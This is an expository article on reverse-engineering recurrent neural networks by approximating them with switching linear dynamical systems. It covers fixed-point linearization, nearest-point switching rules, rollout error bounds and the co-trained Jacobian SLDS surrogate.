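# Approximating recurrent neural networks with switching linear dynamical systems

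## Recurrent networks, fixed points and switching linear systems

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used RNNs for speech recognition and sentiment analysis, and neuroscientists use them to model recordings from large populations of neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. It is hard to tell from the weights how the network does this, because even a small network of 128 units can have 16,384 recurrent connections.

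Linear systems are much easier to understand than recurrent neural networks (RNNs), because standard algebra gives their behaviour in full. One way to study a trained RNN is therefore to replace it with a simpler model, called a surrogate. The surrogates here are switching linear dynamical systems (SLDS), which consist of several linear systems and a rule that decides which one governs the next step. This idea builds on the older practice of finding the points where a trained network's state barely changes from one step to the next and approximating the network there.

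### The update and its linearization

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state at step $t$ and $u_t$ for the input. The network applies the same function over and over:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

In the simplest ("vanilla") RNN, $F$ multiplies the old state and the input by weight matrices, adds the results and a constant vector, and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each entry. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has an equation of the same form, but its $F$ includes extra terms that control how much of the old state is kept.

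For a constant input $u^*$, a fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update leaves unchanged, so that $h^* = F(h^*, u^*)$. A slow point is a hidden state that the update changes only slightly. Changing $u^*$ can move or remove either kind of point. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. For each of 51 input values, they found a fixed point that did not exist without that input.

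Close to a chosen point, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the update:

$$F(h, u) \approx F(h^*, u^*) + J\,(h - h^*) + B\,(u - u^*)$$

The matrix $J = \partial F/\partial h$ is the Jacobian, which determines how small changes in the state pass through one step. $B = \partial F/\partial u$ does the same for small changes in the input. At a fixed point the first term equals $h^*$, and subtracting it from both sides leaves a linear system:

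$$h_t - h^* \approx J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + B\,(u_t - u^*)$$

This is the linearization around $h^*$. The same derivation around a slow point leaves a small constant term, $F(h^*, u^*) - h^*$, which acts as a steady drift.

The eigenvalues of $J$ determine what becomes of a small push. Displace the state along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and after $k$ steps without further input the displacement is $\lambda^k$ times its original size. It decays if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$, and a complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state oscillate as it does so. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1 the displacement stays for ever, which is what a memory needs. Close to 1 may be good enough. Over a trial of 25 steps an eigenvalue of 0.99 preserves 78% of a displacement, while 0.9 preserves only 7%. (In continuous time, where $F$ gives the velocity of the state instead of its next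 value, perfect memory corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0. Sussillo and Barak use that convention.)

The right eigenvector for an eigenvalue is the direction in which that mode moves the state. The dot product of the left eigenvector with an input's effect, $B(u_t - u^*)$, gives the amount that enters the mode, so an effect perpendicular to the left eigenvector contributes nothing to the mode.

A fixed point whose eigenvalues all have modulus below 1 is an attractor. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others. A marginally stable point has eigenvalues at or very near 1, so some displacements neither grow nor fade. A line attractor is a line of fixed points that attracts nearby states, and the state's position along it can store a quantity.

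### Finding the points

Attractors are easy to find: run the network and wait for it to settle. Running the dynamics backwards finds the points that repel in every direction. Neither trick finds saddles, and saddles turn out to matter. Sussillo and Barak's solution was to turn the search into a minimization. In discrete time, the form that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives, the quantity to minimize is half the squared step size:

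$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, u^*) - h \rVert^2$$

It is zero at fixed points and nowhere else, whether they are stable or not.

The analyst runs the trained network on ordinary trials, records its hidden states and picks a random subset of them as starting points. From each one, a numerical optimizer adjusts $h$ to reduce $q$. If $q$ falls below a chosen tolerance, the analyst keeps the resulting point and computes the Jacobian there, along with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The search needs several starting points because $q$ can have many local minima. Taking them from real trajectories keeps the search near the states that the network visits, but doesn't guarantee that it finds every point.

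Some runs stop at a local minimum where $q$ is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a two-variable system in continuous time:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

Setting both velocities to zero gives $(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 = -a$. There are two fixed points when $a$ is negative, they merge at $a = 0$, and there are none when $a$ is positive. When $a$ is slightly positive, motion near $x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ is still very slow and trajectories funnel through that region. A search for only exact fixed points would miss this slow region, which is the main feature of the system.

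According to Sussillo and Barak, linearizing around a fixed or slow point is valid where the linear term of the expansion dominates both the constant and quadratic terms. At a fixed point the constant term is zero, so the displacement from the point only has to be small. At a slow point the displacement must also be large enough for the linear term to dominate the constant drift, so the approximation holds in a ring-shaped region around the point.

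A 100-unit network that had to output the average of its last two input pulses used slow points as memory. The task requires storing two numbers, and the network held them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The drift along the sheet was mapped by running the network for 1,000 seconds. A normal trial took about 30 seconds, so the drift was negligible during the task.

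Whether a point counts as fixed or merely slow therefore depends partly on the tolerance the analyst chooses. *JEDI* (2026), which applies a modified version of a standard fixed-point toolkit, uses a speed tolerance of $10^{-15}$ for a simulated memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex. Fixed points give a more stable description of a trained network than its weights do. According to the survey of this work in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task end up with widely different weights but the same topology of fixed points.

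### What the Hartman-Grobman theorem guarantees

The Hartman-Grobman theorem is the usual theoretical support for using linearizations to study a nonlinear network. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which in discrete time are those where the Jacobian is invertible and has no eigenvalue of modulus 1. The University of Nebraska lecture note *Hartman-Grobman Theorem* proves, for discrete-time maps, that a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns the nonlinear update into its linearization in a small neighbourhood of such a point. States that approach the fixed point under one system correspond to states that approach it under the other, and the same is true of states that leave.

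The Hartman-Grobman theorem's guarantee is qualitative, with no size for the neighbourhood where it holds and no bound on prediction error. Zhang, Lu and Zhang (2017) point out in *Differentiability of the conjugacy in the Hartman-Grobman Theorem* that the change of coordinates is in general not even Lipschitz continuous (it can stretch small distances by an unbounded factor), however smooth the original map is. A linearization can therefore have the right qualitative behaviour and still predict the next twenty hidden states poorly.

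The theorem does not apply when the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of modulus 1, because the terms that linearization drops can then determine whether the fixed point is stable. For example, the maps $h \mapsto h - h^3$ and $h \mapsto h + h^3$ both have a fixed point at zero with a Jacobian of 1, so they have the same linearization, the identity map. However, nearby states move slowly towards zero under the first map and slowly away from it under the second.

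This is a problem because memory requires eigenvalues of 1. Every point on a line attractor is non-hyperbolic, and the theorem does not cover slow points, since they are not fixed points. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge the problem with non-hyperbolic points but write that it has not seemed to be a major issue in practice. This empirical claim can be tested on a given network. In the sine-wave network, the trajectories ran far from the fixed points, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Sussillo and Barak measured the terms of the expansion and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one for all 51 trajectories. The eigenvalues at the fixed points also matched the target frequencies closely.

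### Switching linear systems

A switching linear dynamical system has a continuous state, as an RNN does, and a discrete state $z_t$ that takes one of $K$ values:

$$h_t = A^{(z_t)} h_{t-1} + V^{(z_t)} u_t + b^{(z_t)} + \text{noise}$$

The discrete state $z_t$ determines the matrix $A$, the input matrix $V$ and the bias $b$ for the step. In the basic model, $z_t$ follows a Markov chain, so the probability of its next value depends only on its current value and not on the continuous state $h$. In the recurrent SLDS (rSLDS), that probability can depend on $h$ as well. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, present the SLDS as an extension of the hidden Markov model in which each discrete state has its own linear dynamics. One of their examples is a dancing honey bee that changes from a waggle to a right turn.

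The connection with fixed points takes one line of algebra. Rearranged, the linearization around $h^*$ reads

$$h_t \approx J h_{t-1} + B u_t + (h^* - J h^* - B u^*)$$

which is one regime of an SLDS, with $A = J$, $V = B$ and the bracket as $b$. A trained network with $K$ known fixed points therefore supplies $K$ sets of matrices. It does not supply the rule for $z_t$.

Switching models are much older than this use of them. Ackerson and Fu (1970), in *On state estimation in switching environments*, studied linear systems whose disturbances come from one of several Gaussian distributions, with Markov switching among them. Chang and Athans (1977), in *Hypothesis Testing and State Estimation for Discrete Systems with Finite-Valued Switching Parameters*, were motivated by re-entry vehicles, which fall ballistically, may manoeuvre at medium altitude and then return to ballistic flight. A tracker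 has to infer both the vehicle's position and its current regime from noisy measurements.

The second half of that problem takes a lot of computation, because two regimes give over 33 million possible regime histories after 25 steps. Chang and Athans concluded that under Markov switching among $N$ regimes, $N^2$ filters suffice for the optimal estimate. *Switching Kalman Filters* (Murphy, 1998) brought the tracking literature together with machine-learning methods for fitting the parameters. Murphy counts exponentially many histories in the Markov case too and treats the faster schemes as approximations. Murphy is right, because merging histories replaces a mixture of Gaussians with a single Gaussian, which only approximates the optimal estimate. The difficulty mostly disappears when the continuous state is visible, because then only $z_t$ is hidden and exact inference is fast. This is the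 case for a trained RNN, since every hidden state can be recorded.

Control theorists also developed a deterministic version. *Nonlinear regulation* (Sontag, 1981) analysed discrete-time systems whose state space is divided into finitely many regions with flat boundaries. Each region has its own affine rule (a linear map plus a constant), so the location of the state determines which rule applies. Sontag used these piecewise-linear systems to approximate more general nonlinear ones.

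### Two test tasks

One of two small tasks that recur in this literature is $n$-bit flip-flop memory, in which the network has $n$ input channels and $n$ outputs. A pulse of +1 or −1 on a channel sets the matching output to that value. The output must hold the value until a pulse of the opposite sign arrives on the same channel, and must ignore the other channels. The network therefore needs $2^n$ distinguishable memories.

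Sussillo and Barak trained a 1,000-unit network on the three-bit version, searched for fixed points from 600 recorded states, and found 26. Eight were attractors, one per memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles between the memories, each with a single unstable direction. To check that the saddles mattered, they increased the size of the input pulse for one transition from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle, until the state crossed to the new memory.

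Versions of the flip-flop task differ in ways that affect the results. Sussillo and Barak's pulses are brief and rare. Smith and colleagues draw −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability on every channel at each of 25 steps, so their network must rewrite its memory almost constantly, with little time to settle. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, still use two- and three-bit flip-flops, partly because a task with many fixed points is a demanding test for a compact model.

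The context-dependent integration task comes from an experiment by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, which *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics observed during cognitive tasks* summarises. Macaque monkeys watched randomly moving coloured dots and reported either the dominant colour or the dominant direction of motion, depending on the context. In the network version, two noisy input streams represent motion and colour, and a constant context signal indicates which one is relevant. The network must output the running sum of that stream and ignore the other. In the trials that Smith and colleagues used for evaluation, even the strongest evidence had a mean of 0.04 per step, with a noise standard deviation of 0.125, so no single step is very informative.

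In the known solution in vanilla networks, each context has its own line attractor, and the position along the line represents the running sum. Each attractor has an eigenvalue of 1, and the right eigenvector for that eigenvalue, called the choice axis, points along the line. The left eigenvector, called the selection vector, overlaps strongly with the relevant input and is nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant input, so the irrelevant input reaches the network but hardly changes the sum.

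### From linearizations to a surrogate

Fixed-point analysis is still the natural place to start, but it "remains local", as Tamura and Tanaka put it, and doesn't describe how a network moves from the neighbourhood of one fixed point to that of another. A surrogate has to include those transitions, and there are three ways to obtain one. The first is to train the surrogate together with the network, as Smith and colleagues do with the Jacobian SLDS (JSLDS), whose linear systems are the network's Jacobians. The second is to fit a switching model to hidden states recorded from a network that has already been trained. The third is to build the network from piecewise-linear units, which makes the network itself a switching linear system, so no approximation is needed.

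## Why a list of linearizations is not yet a model

Fixed-point analysis produces a list of linearizations. To predict what a network does from a given state, an analyst has to pick one, apply it for one step, and then pick again. Smith and colleagues say that one of the method's drawbacks is that it has no rule for this choice, since the search returns points with no direct link to locations in state space.

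Control engineers know this problem from gain scheduling, where they design a controller for a nonlinear system by solving a linear design problem at each of several operating points. In *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, Leith and Leithead warn against confusing a family of linear systems with a single dynamical system. Each linearization describes displacements from its own equilibrium, so the same state has different coordinates in each one. The stability guarantees for such families require the system to stay close to its equilibria and move slowly from one to the next. Leith and Leithead say that people who cite these guarantees rarely work out whether their system is slow enough. A recurrent network that receives a new input at every step may well move too fast.

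### Any rule gives a switching system

Let $k(h)$ be the list entry that the analyst picks at state $h$. The surrogate is then

$$G(h, u) = h^*_{k(h)} + J_{k(h)}\,(h - h^*_{k(h)}) + B_{k(h)}\,(u - u^*)$$

(A slow point also adds a small constant drift.) For any function $k$, this is an SLDS without noise in which the continuous state determines the discrete state. An analyst who linearizes around different points in different parts of the state space has therefore adopted a switching rule, even without writing it down.

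The usual rule is to take the fixed point nearest to the current state in Euclidean distance. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, used it on networks that read a review word by word and judge whether it is positive or negative. Smith and colleagues used it as the baseline for their own method. A state is equally far from points $i$ and $j$ when

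$$2\,(h^*_j - h^*_i)\cdot h = \lVert h^*_j\rVert^2 - \lVert h^*_i\rVert^2$$

This equation is linear in $h$, so the boundaries between regions are flat. The nearest-point rule therefore gives a piecewise-linear system of the kind Sontag studied, with boundaries that depend only on where the fixed points lie.

### An example with one unit

A network with one unit and no input is enough to show what can go wrong:

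$$x_t = \tanh(2x_{t-1})$$

The network has three fixed points. The slope at 0 is 2, so that point repels. The other two are at about ±0.9575, where the slope is about 0.166, so they attract. The network is a one-bit memory because every positive starting value leads to 0.9575 and every negative one to −0.9575.

For positive states, the nearest-point rule gives

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & x < 0.479 \\ 0.9575 + 0.166\,(x - 0.9575) & x > 0.479 \end{cases}$$

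At the boundary, the first line predicts a next state of 0.958 and the second predicts 0.878. The two predictions differ by 0.080, and both are higher than the network's actual next state, 0.743.

The table shows the network's trajectory from an initial state of 0.1. For the one-step prediction, the surrogate starts each step from the network's true previous state, whereas in the rollout it starts from its own previous prediction.

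| Step | Network | One-step prediction | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.751 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.904 | 0.931 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.953 |

The rollout reaches the right attractor, but about a step early. This surrogate reaches the right attractor from every starting value, which may be enough for an analyst if nothing disturbs the network. But the timing matters when there are inputs. If a pulse lowers the state by 0.7 just after step 3, the network drops from 0.636 to −0.064 and settles at −0.9575. The surrogate drops from 0.8 to 0.1 and settles at 0.9575, so it ends up with the opposite bit.

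### Nearest is not the same as best

The boundary that matters for the dynamics is at 0, where the two basins of attraction meet. The value 0.479 is just half of 0.9575, and nothing special happens in the network there.

The rule doesn't minimize the error either. For positive $x$, the curve $\tanh(2x)$ bends downwards, so all its tangent lines lie above it and the lower of two linear predictions is always the better one. The two lines cross at 0.435. Between 0.435 and 0.479, the nearest-point rule picks the worse linearization. Moving the boundary to 0.435 would cut the largest one-step error from 0.214 to 0.169 and make the surrogate continuous. (It wouldn't change the rollout in the table, which jumps from 0.4 to 0.8 with either boundary.)

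Continuity is worth having because, without it, a tiny change in the starting value can move the surrogate a long way. With the nearest-point boundary, starts of 0.119 and 0.120 take the surrogate to 0.952 and 0.878 after three steps, while the network reaches 0.702 and 0.705. The surrogate's value falls by 0.074 when it should rise by 0.003. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) describes a related artefact in recurrent SLDS models, which may oscillate between regimes near a boundary because the regimes' dynamics don't match there.

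When the state has more than one coordinate, Euclidean distance also depends on how each coordinate is scaled. For example, with fixed points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), a state at (0.9, 0) is nearer the first, at a distance of 0.9 against 1.005. Dividing the second coordinate by ten throughout moves the second fixed point to (1, 0.1), only 0.14 from the state. The nearest-point rule now gives the second linearization instead of the first, even though the rescaling changes neither the dynamics nor what each linearization predicts.

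### Missing entries

Smith and colleagues write that switching between fixed points would be very accurate if one could select the correct point and there were always one nearby. Even with a perfect rule for selecting the point, there may not be one nearby. The state of the one-unit network changes fastest at about 0.441, where it moves by 0.266 in a single step. Both linearizations are poor there, and a search for fixed and slow points will never return a point in that area.

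In piecewise-linear networks, we can check exactly which linear regions a list of fixed points leaves out. Tamura and Tanaka sort the regions that such a network visits by whether each contains a fixed point of its own linear rule, and some do not. A network may also avoid fixed points altogether. In the usual solution to context-dependent integration, approximate fixed points densely cover the area that the trajectories cross, so there is always one nearby. However, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports a network that solves the task without moving along fixed or slow points, and others that hold discrete memories without fixed-point attractors.

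Negation in the sentiment networks is a more practical case. In a single linear system, the effects of successive words add up, so "not" cannot reverse the effect of "bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found out how a GRU does this. The network stores the sentiment so far as a position along an approximate line attractor. The word "not" pushes the state off that line, and the state takes 5 to 10 words to return. Until it returns, the input Jacobian $B$ is different, so the next words have different effects.

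No fixed point on the line has this altered $B$. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found it by linearizing with respect to the input alone, around the state that the network reaches just after "not". In experiments with a small artificial language, linearizations at the fixed points did capture the return to the line. The list of fixed-point linearizations therefore described how long the effect of "not" lasts, but not the effect itself.

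Leith and Leithead describe a more general remedy, a "velocity-based" linearization that tracks the rate of change of the state and exists at every operating point, however far from equilibrium. A combination of these linearizations can approximate the original system to any desired accuracy. But the list can become very long, which is a problem for interpretation because an explanation with a separate entry for every state is hardly simpler than the network.

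### The error of a single step

Taylor's theorem gives the error of one linearization. In one dimension, with $x^*$ a fixed point,

$$F(x) = x^* + F'(x^*)(x - x^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(\xi)(x - x^*)^2$$

for some $\xi$ between $x$ and $x^*$. The surrogate drops the last term. With many units, the same argument bounds the one-step error by

$$\lVert F(h) - G(h)\rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} M \lVert h - h^*\rVert^2$$

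where $M$ bounds the second derivatives on the segment between the two points. (Changes in the input add similar terms.) Doubling the distance can quadruple the error.

For $\tanh(2x)$, the second derivative never exceeds 3.08 in size, so the error is at most 1.54 times the squared distance. At the boundary this bound is 0.353, and the actual errors are 0.214 for the linearization at 0 and 0.135 for the one at 0.9575. The errors differ at equal distances because the curvature differs. The second derivative vanishes at 0, so the error there at first grows with the cube of the distance, whereas at 0.9575 it grows with the square from the start. A rule based on distance alone does not account for $M$, so the nearest point need not give the smallest error.

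### From one step to a whole trial

In a rollout, each step adds a new error and also passes on the old one. Let $h_n$ be the network's state after $n$ steps, $\hat h_n$ the surrogate's, and $e_n$ the distance between them. Leaving the input out of the notation and adding and subtracting $G(h_n)$ gives

$$e_{n+1} \le \lVert G(\hat h_n) - G(h_n)\rVert + \lVert G(h_n) - F(h_n)\rVert \le K e_n + \Delta$$

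Here $\Delta$ is the largest one-step error and $K$ is the surrogate's expansion rate, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Since $e_0 = 0$, repeated substitution leads to a geometric series:

$$e_n \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

If $K$ is below 1, the total never exceeds $\Delta/(1-K)$. If $K = 1$, it can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If $K$ is above 1, it can grow exponentially.

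*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of this bound that also covers random transitions. It shows that $K$ can be the smaller of two expansion rates, the model's and the true system's. The nearest-point surrogate has no finite rate, because it jumps at its boundaries and can pull apart two almost identical states there. The bound therefore has to use the network's rate, which is 2 for $\tanh(2x)$.

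With that value, the bound after four steps is 0.214 × 15, or about 3.2, which is useless for a state between −1 and 1. The bound assumes the worst stretching and the worst one-step error at every step. Here the error can be tracked exactly, because the network and the surrogate are in the same region at every step of the table. At step 3, the surrogate doubles the old error of 0.025 and adds a new one of 0.115, for a total of 0.164. At step 4, the slope near the attractor is 0.166, so only 0.027 of that error remains, and a new error of 0.050 brings the total to 0.077.

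A line attractor does not damp errors along the line. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed an LSTM (long short-term memory, another gated network) trained on Yelp reviews, and found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve. The slowest mode decayed with a time constant of around 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999. If every step adds an error of the same size and sign in this mode, the total after an average review of about 175 words is about 160 times the error of one step. In a mode with a time constant of three words, the total would never exceed about 3.5 times that error. The slow decay that lets the network accumulate evidence also makes its surrogate accumulate errors. The network's output depends on the position along the line, so these errors affect it directly.

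This explains the results of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. Their one-step error was around 10% of the norm of the hidden-state vector, but over many steps the linearized trajectories diverged from the true ones. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so they attributed the poor performance to the approximation rather than to the limited expressive power of linear systems. Direct training is also an easier problem, because the model doesn't have to reproduce the LSTM's hidden states.

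One-step prediction resets the surrogate to the true trajectory after every step, so it measures each step's new error without letting errors accumulate. This is why it remained usable when rollouts failed. Smith and colleagues also had to use it for their nearest-point baseline, where one-step errors still averaged roughly 30 to 40%. A low one-step error is weaker evidence for the surrogate if the network's state changes little at each step, because predicting no change would also score well.

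Some early work tested surrogates over more than one step. Sussillo and Barak ran a nearest-point surrogate for 20 seconds for their network that averages the last two input pulses. They let the full network process each one-second pulse, then started both systems from the resulting state and compared their stored values. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the newest pulse and 0.074 for the one before. For pulses between −1 and 1, those are typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27.

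The conditions favoured the surrogate, which had 2,000 expansion points on the network's two-dimensional sheet of slow points and received no input during the rollout that could push the state away from them. Sussillo and Barak chose the tolerance for these points as a compromise, because a stricter tolerance gives better linear systems but covers the sheet less completely. Halving the spacing between points on a sheet takes four times as many points and cuts the bound on the one-step error to a quarter. In ten dimensions, halving the spacing would take 1,024 times as many.

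### The case for ad hoc linearization

Many questions about a network can be answered without a surrogate that runs on its own. In the one-unit example, the three fixed points and their slopes are enough to show, without a switching rule, that the network stores one bit, that the sign of the starting value determines the bit's value, and that small disturbances shrink to a sixth of their size at each step.

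Ad hoc linearization also leaves the network unchanged, so its results describe the original network. It works on any trained network with a differentiable update and requires no further training or extra loss terms to balance. Training a surrogate together with the network can change the solution the network learns, as it did in Smith and colleagues' flip-flop experiment.

In the sentiment work, Maheswaranathan and colleagues derived several predictions from the line-attractor hypothesis and checked them at individual fixed points. They predicted, for example, that positive and negative words would have opposite effects along the left eigenvector of the slow mode, and that the right eigenvector would point along the curve of fixed points. Both predictions held across the LSTM's fixed points, and nearly all of the four architectures and three datasets showed the same mechanism. The researchers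 could therefore explain how the network counts positive and negative words, even though their linearized LSTM was a poor classifier.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then tested their account of negation. A plane accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the states that words like "not" and "extremely" produce. Removing the hidden state's component in this plane at every step disrupted the network's handling of such words but left the counting intact. Adding the mechanism to a simple word-counting model raised its accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.57% to 95.63%, compared with 95.84% for the GRU. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a low linearization error would be, because they come from intervening on the network and from using the mechanism to improve another model.

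Other studies need only summary statistics. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) searches for slow points from 1,000 random states in each of two memory periods. It then averages the largest eigenvalue magnitudes over a subset of those points and correlates the result with a property of each network's organisation, a comparison that a switching rule would not improve.

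The defence is weaker when the claim is about the whole computation. An analyst who says that a network works by passing from one linear regime to another is also claiming something about the order and timing of the regimes. Separate linearizations cannot test this, because the test requires a rule for switching between regimes and a rollout of the model under that rule.

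## The Jacobian switching system and how it is trained with the network

The nearest-point surrogate fails where the list has no suitable fixed point, and a better switching rule would not help. In the JSLDS, Smith and colleagues replace the list with a function that returns a point for every state. They train this function and the network together so that the network itself can become easier to linearize.

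### The two equations

The surrogate has its own state $a_t$, with as many entries as the network's hidden state. At each step, a small auxiliary network $E$, the expansion network, maps the previous state to an expansion point:

$$e^*_t = E(a_{t-1})$$

The state then follows the network's linearization around that point:

$$a_t = e^*_t + J(e^*_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e^*_t) + B(e^*_t)\,(u_t - u^*)$$

$J(e)$ and $B(e)$ are the Jacobians of the network's update $F$ with respect to the state and the input, evaluated at hidden state $e$ and input $u^*$. The second equation is the surrogate $G$ from the nearest-point method, with $E(a)$ replacing the nearest entry on a list. The current state therefore determines the regime, similar to how it influences switching in an rSLDS. Because $E$ can return any point, the surrogate can have a few separate regimes or a continuum of them, without anyone choosing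 the number in advance.

The surrogate has no matrices of its own, because it computes $J$ and $B$ from the network's weights. A vanilla network with the update $F(h,u) = \tanh(Wh + Uu + c)$ shows what this means. Its Jacobians are

$$J(e) = D(e)\,W, \qquad B(e) = D(e)\,U$$

where $D(e)$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1 - \tanh^2(\cdot)$, evaluated at $e$ and $u^*$. Every regime uses the same $W$ and $U$ and differs only in how strongly it scales each row. At an exact fixed point the scaling factor of unit $i$ is simply $1 - (e_i^*)^2$, so a unit at 0 passes on its inputs in full and a unit at 0.9 passes on 19% of them.

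This sharing saves parameters. In an ordinary SLDS with 128 state variables and four inputs, each additional regime needs about 17,000 more parameters. The expansion network in Smith and colleagues' experiments has two tanh layers, each as wide as the hidden state. With 128 units and bias terms, it has about 33,000 parameters, roughly as many as two ordinary regimes, and this number stays the same however many regimes the surrogate uses.

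After training, the JSLDS runs without the network's hidden states. It needs a starting state, the inputs, the network's weights $\theta$ and the expansion network's weights $\phi$. Because the JSLDS's matrices depend on $\theta$, deleting a unit from the network would also change those matrices, and the old expansion points might no longer be fixed points.

The update uses $e^*_t$ where the Taylor expansion has $F(e^*_t, u^*)$. The two are equal only at a fixed point, so this substitution constrains the surrogate. If the update kept $F(e^*_t, u^*)$, the expansion network could return $a_{t-1}$ as the expansion point. The surrogate would then compute $F(a_{t-1}, u^*)$ plus a linear input term, which is nearly the original network and explains nothing. With the substitution, the same choice gives $a_t = a_{t-1} + B(u_t - u^*)$, which can only add up the inputs.

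### The reference input

Fixed points are defined only for a constant input, so the surrogate needs a value for $u^*$. In the flip-flop task, Smith and colleagues set it to zero. In context-dependent integration, they set the two noisy streams to zero and the context entries to their values on each trial. The context then cancels out of $u_t - u^*$, but it still affects the scaling factors in $D$, so the same stream can have different effects in the two contexts.

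The expansion network $E$ receives only $a_{t-1}$, not the context. If trials in both contexts start from the same state, they must also share the first expansion point, although the two contexts have different line attractors. Their expansion points can differ only once the states have moved apart. Giving $E$ the input as well would solve this, and Smith and colleagues list that option among several they leave for future work.

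The surrogate also constrains how a task codes its inputs. Once $e^*_t$ is known, the input's effect is $B(u_t - u^*)$, which is linear in $u_t$. If each flip-flop channel carried a single number, with $u^* = 0$, pulses of +1 and −1 would have exactly opposite effects. But when the stored value is +1, another +1 should do nothing, while −1 should flip it. Smith and colleagues therefore give each channel two input lines, one for each sign. Each line has its own column in $B$, so in a given regime one column can have no effect while the other flips the stored value.

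### The four-part loss

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{RNN}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}} + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_a R_a$$

The two task losses measure how well the network and the surrogate solve the task. Both systems use the same output function. The other terms are penalties:

$$R_e = \sum_t \lVert e^*_t - F(e^*_t, u^*)\rVert^2, \qquad R_a = \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t\rVert^2$$

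The network's task loss prevents a trivial solution. If every weight in both networks were zero, all states and expansion points would stay at zero and both penalties would vanish, but the network would not perform its task.

The fixed-point penalty $R_e$ is twice the quantity $q$ from Sussillo and Barak's search, summed over the expansion points of a trial. Without it, the surrogate could make accurate predictions by expanding around points that are not fixed points. For example, the one-unit network $x_t = \tanh(2x_{t-1})$ moves from a state of 0.4 to 0.664, and expanding around 0.109 in the JSLDS equation also gives 0.664. But 0.109 is not a fixed point, since the network moves from there to 0.215 in one step. The prediction is right only because two errors cancel, and the eigenvalue at 0.109 gives no information about where the network settles.

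$R_e$ alone is not enough either, because an expansion network that returned the same fixed point for every state would reduce it to zero, however poor the predictions. The agreement penalty $R_a$ rules this out and also keeps the two systems from solving the task in different ways. $R_a$ compares whole rollouts, because the surrogate computes $a_t$ from its own previous state. An error that appears at step 3 of a 25-step trial and never decays therefore adds to the penalty 23 times. Training thus directly discourages the accumulation of errors that ruined earlier linearized rollouts.

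$R_a$ weights errors in all directions of state space equally, although some directions hardly affect the output. The surrogate's task loss adds a penalty for errors that do affect the output.

Smith and colleagues used these weights in their experiments:

| Term | Flip-flop memory | Context-dependent integration | Recordings from a monkey's motor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's task loss | 3 | 1 | 1 |
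| Surrogate's task loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-point penalty $R_e$ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement penalty $R_a$ | 10 | 10 | 20 |

They advise giving $R_e$ the highest priority, since a surrogate that fails to find fixed points defeats the purpose of the method. The weight on $R_a$ should be large enough to keep the states close, but on some tasks this term conflicts with the task losses. They report that the weights were fairly easy to choose. Because the terms have different natural sizes and the residuals at good expansion points are tiny, the ratio of 100 to 10 doesn't mean that $R_e$ contributes ten times as much to the total.

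Each optimization step updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ together by backpropagation through time. Sussillo and Barak's search can only move a candidate point until it reaches a fixed point of a finished network, but co-training can also change the network until the candidate becomes a fixed point. Similarly, co-training can reduce $R_a$ by improving the surrogate or by making the network more linear. The surrogate's accuracy is therefore measured on a network that training has adapted to the surrogate, and a network trained on the task alone may be harder to approximate.

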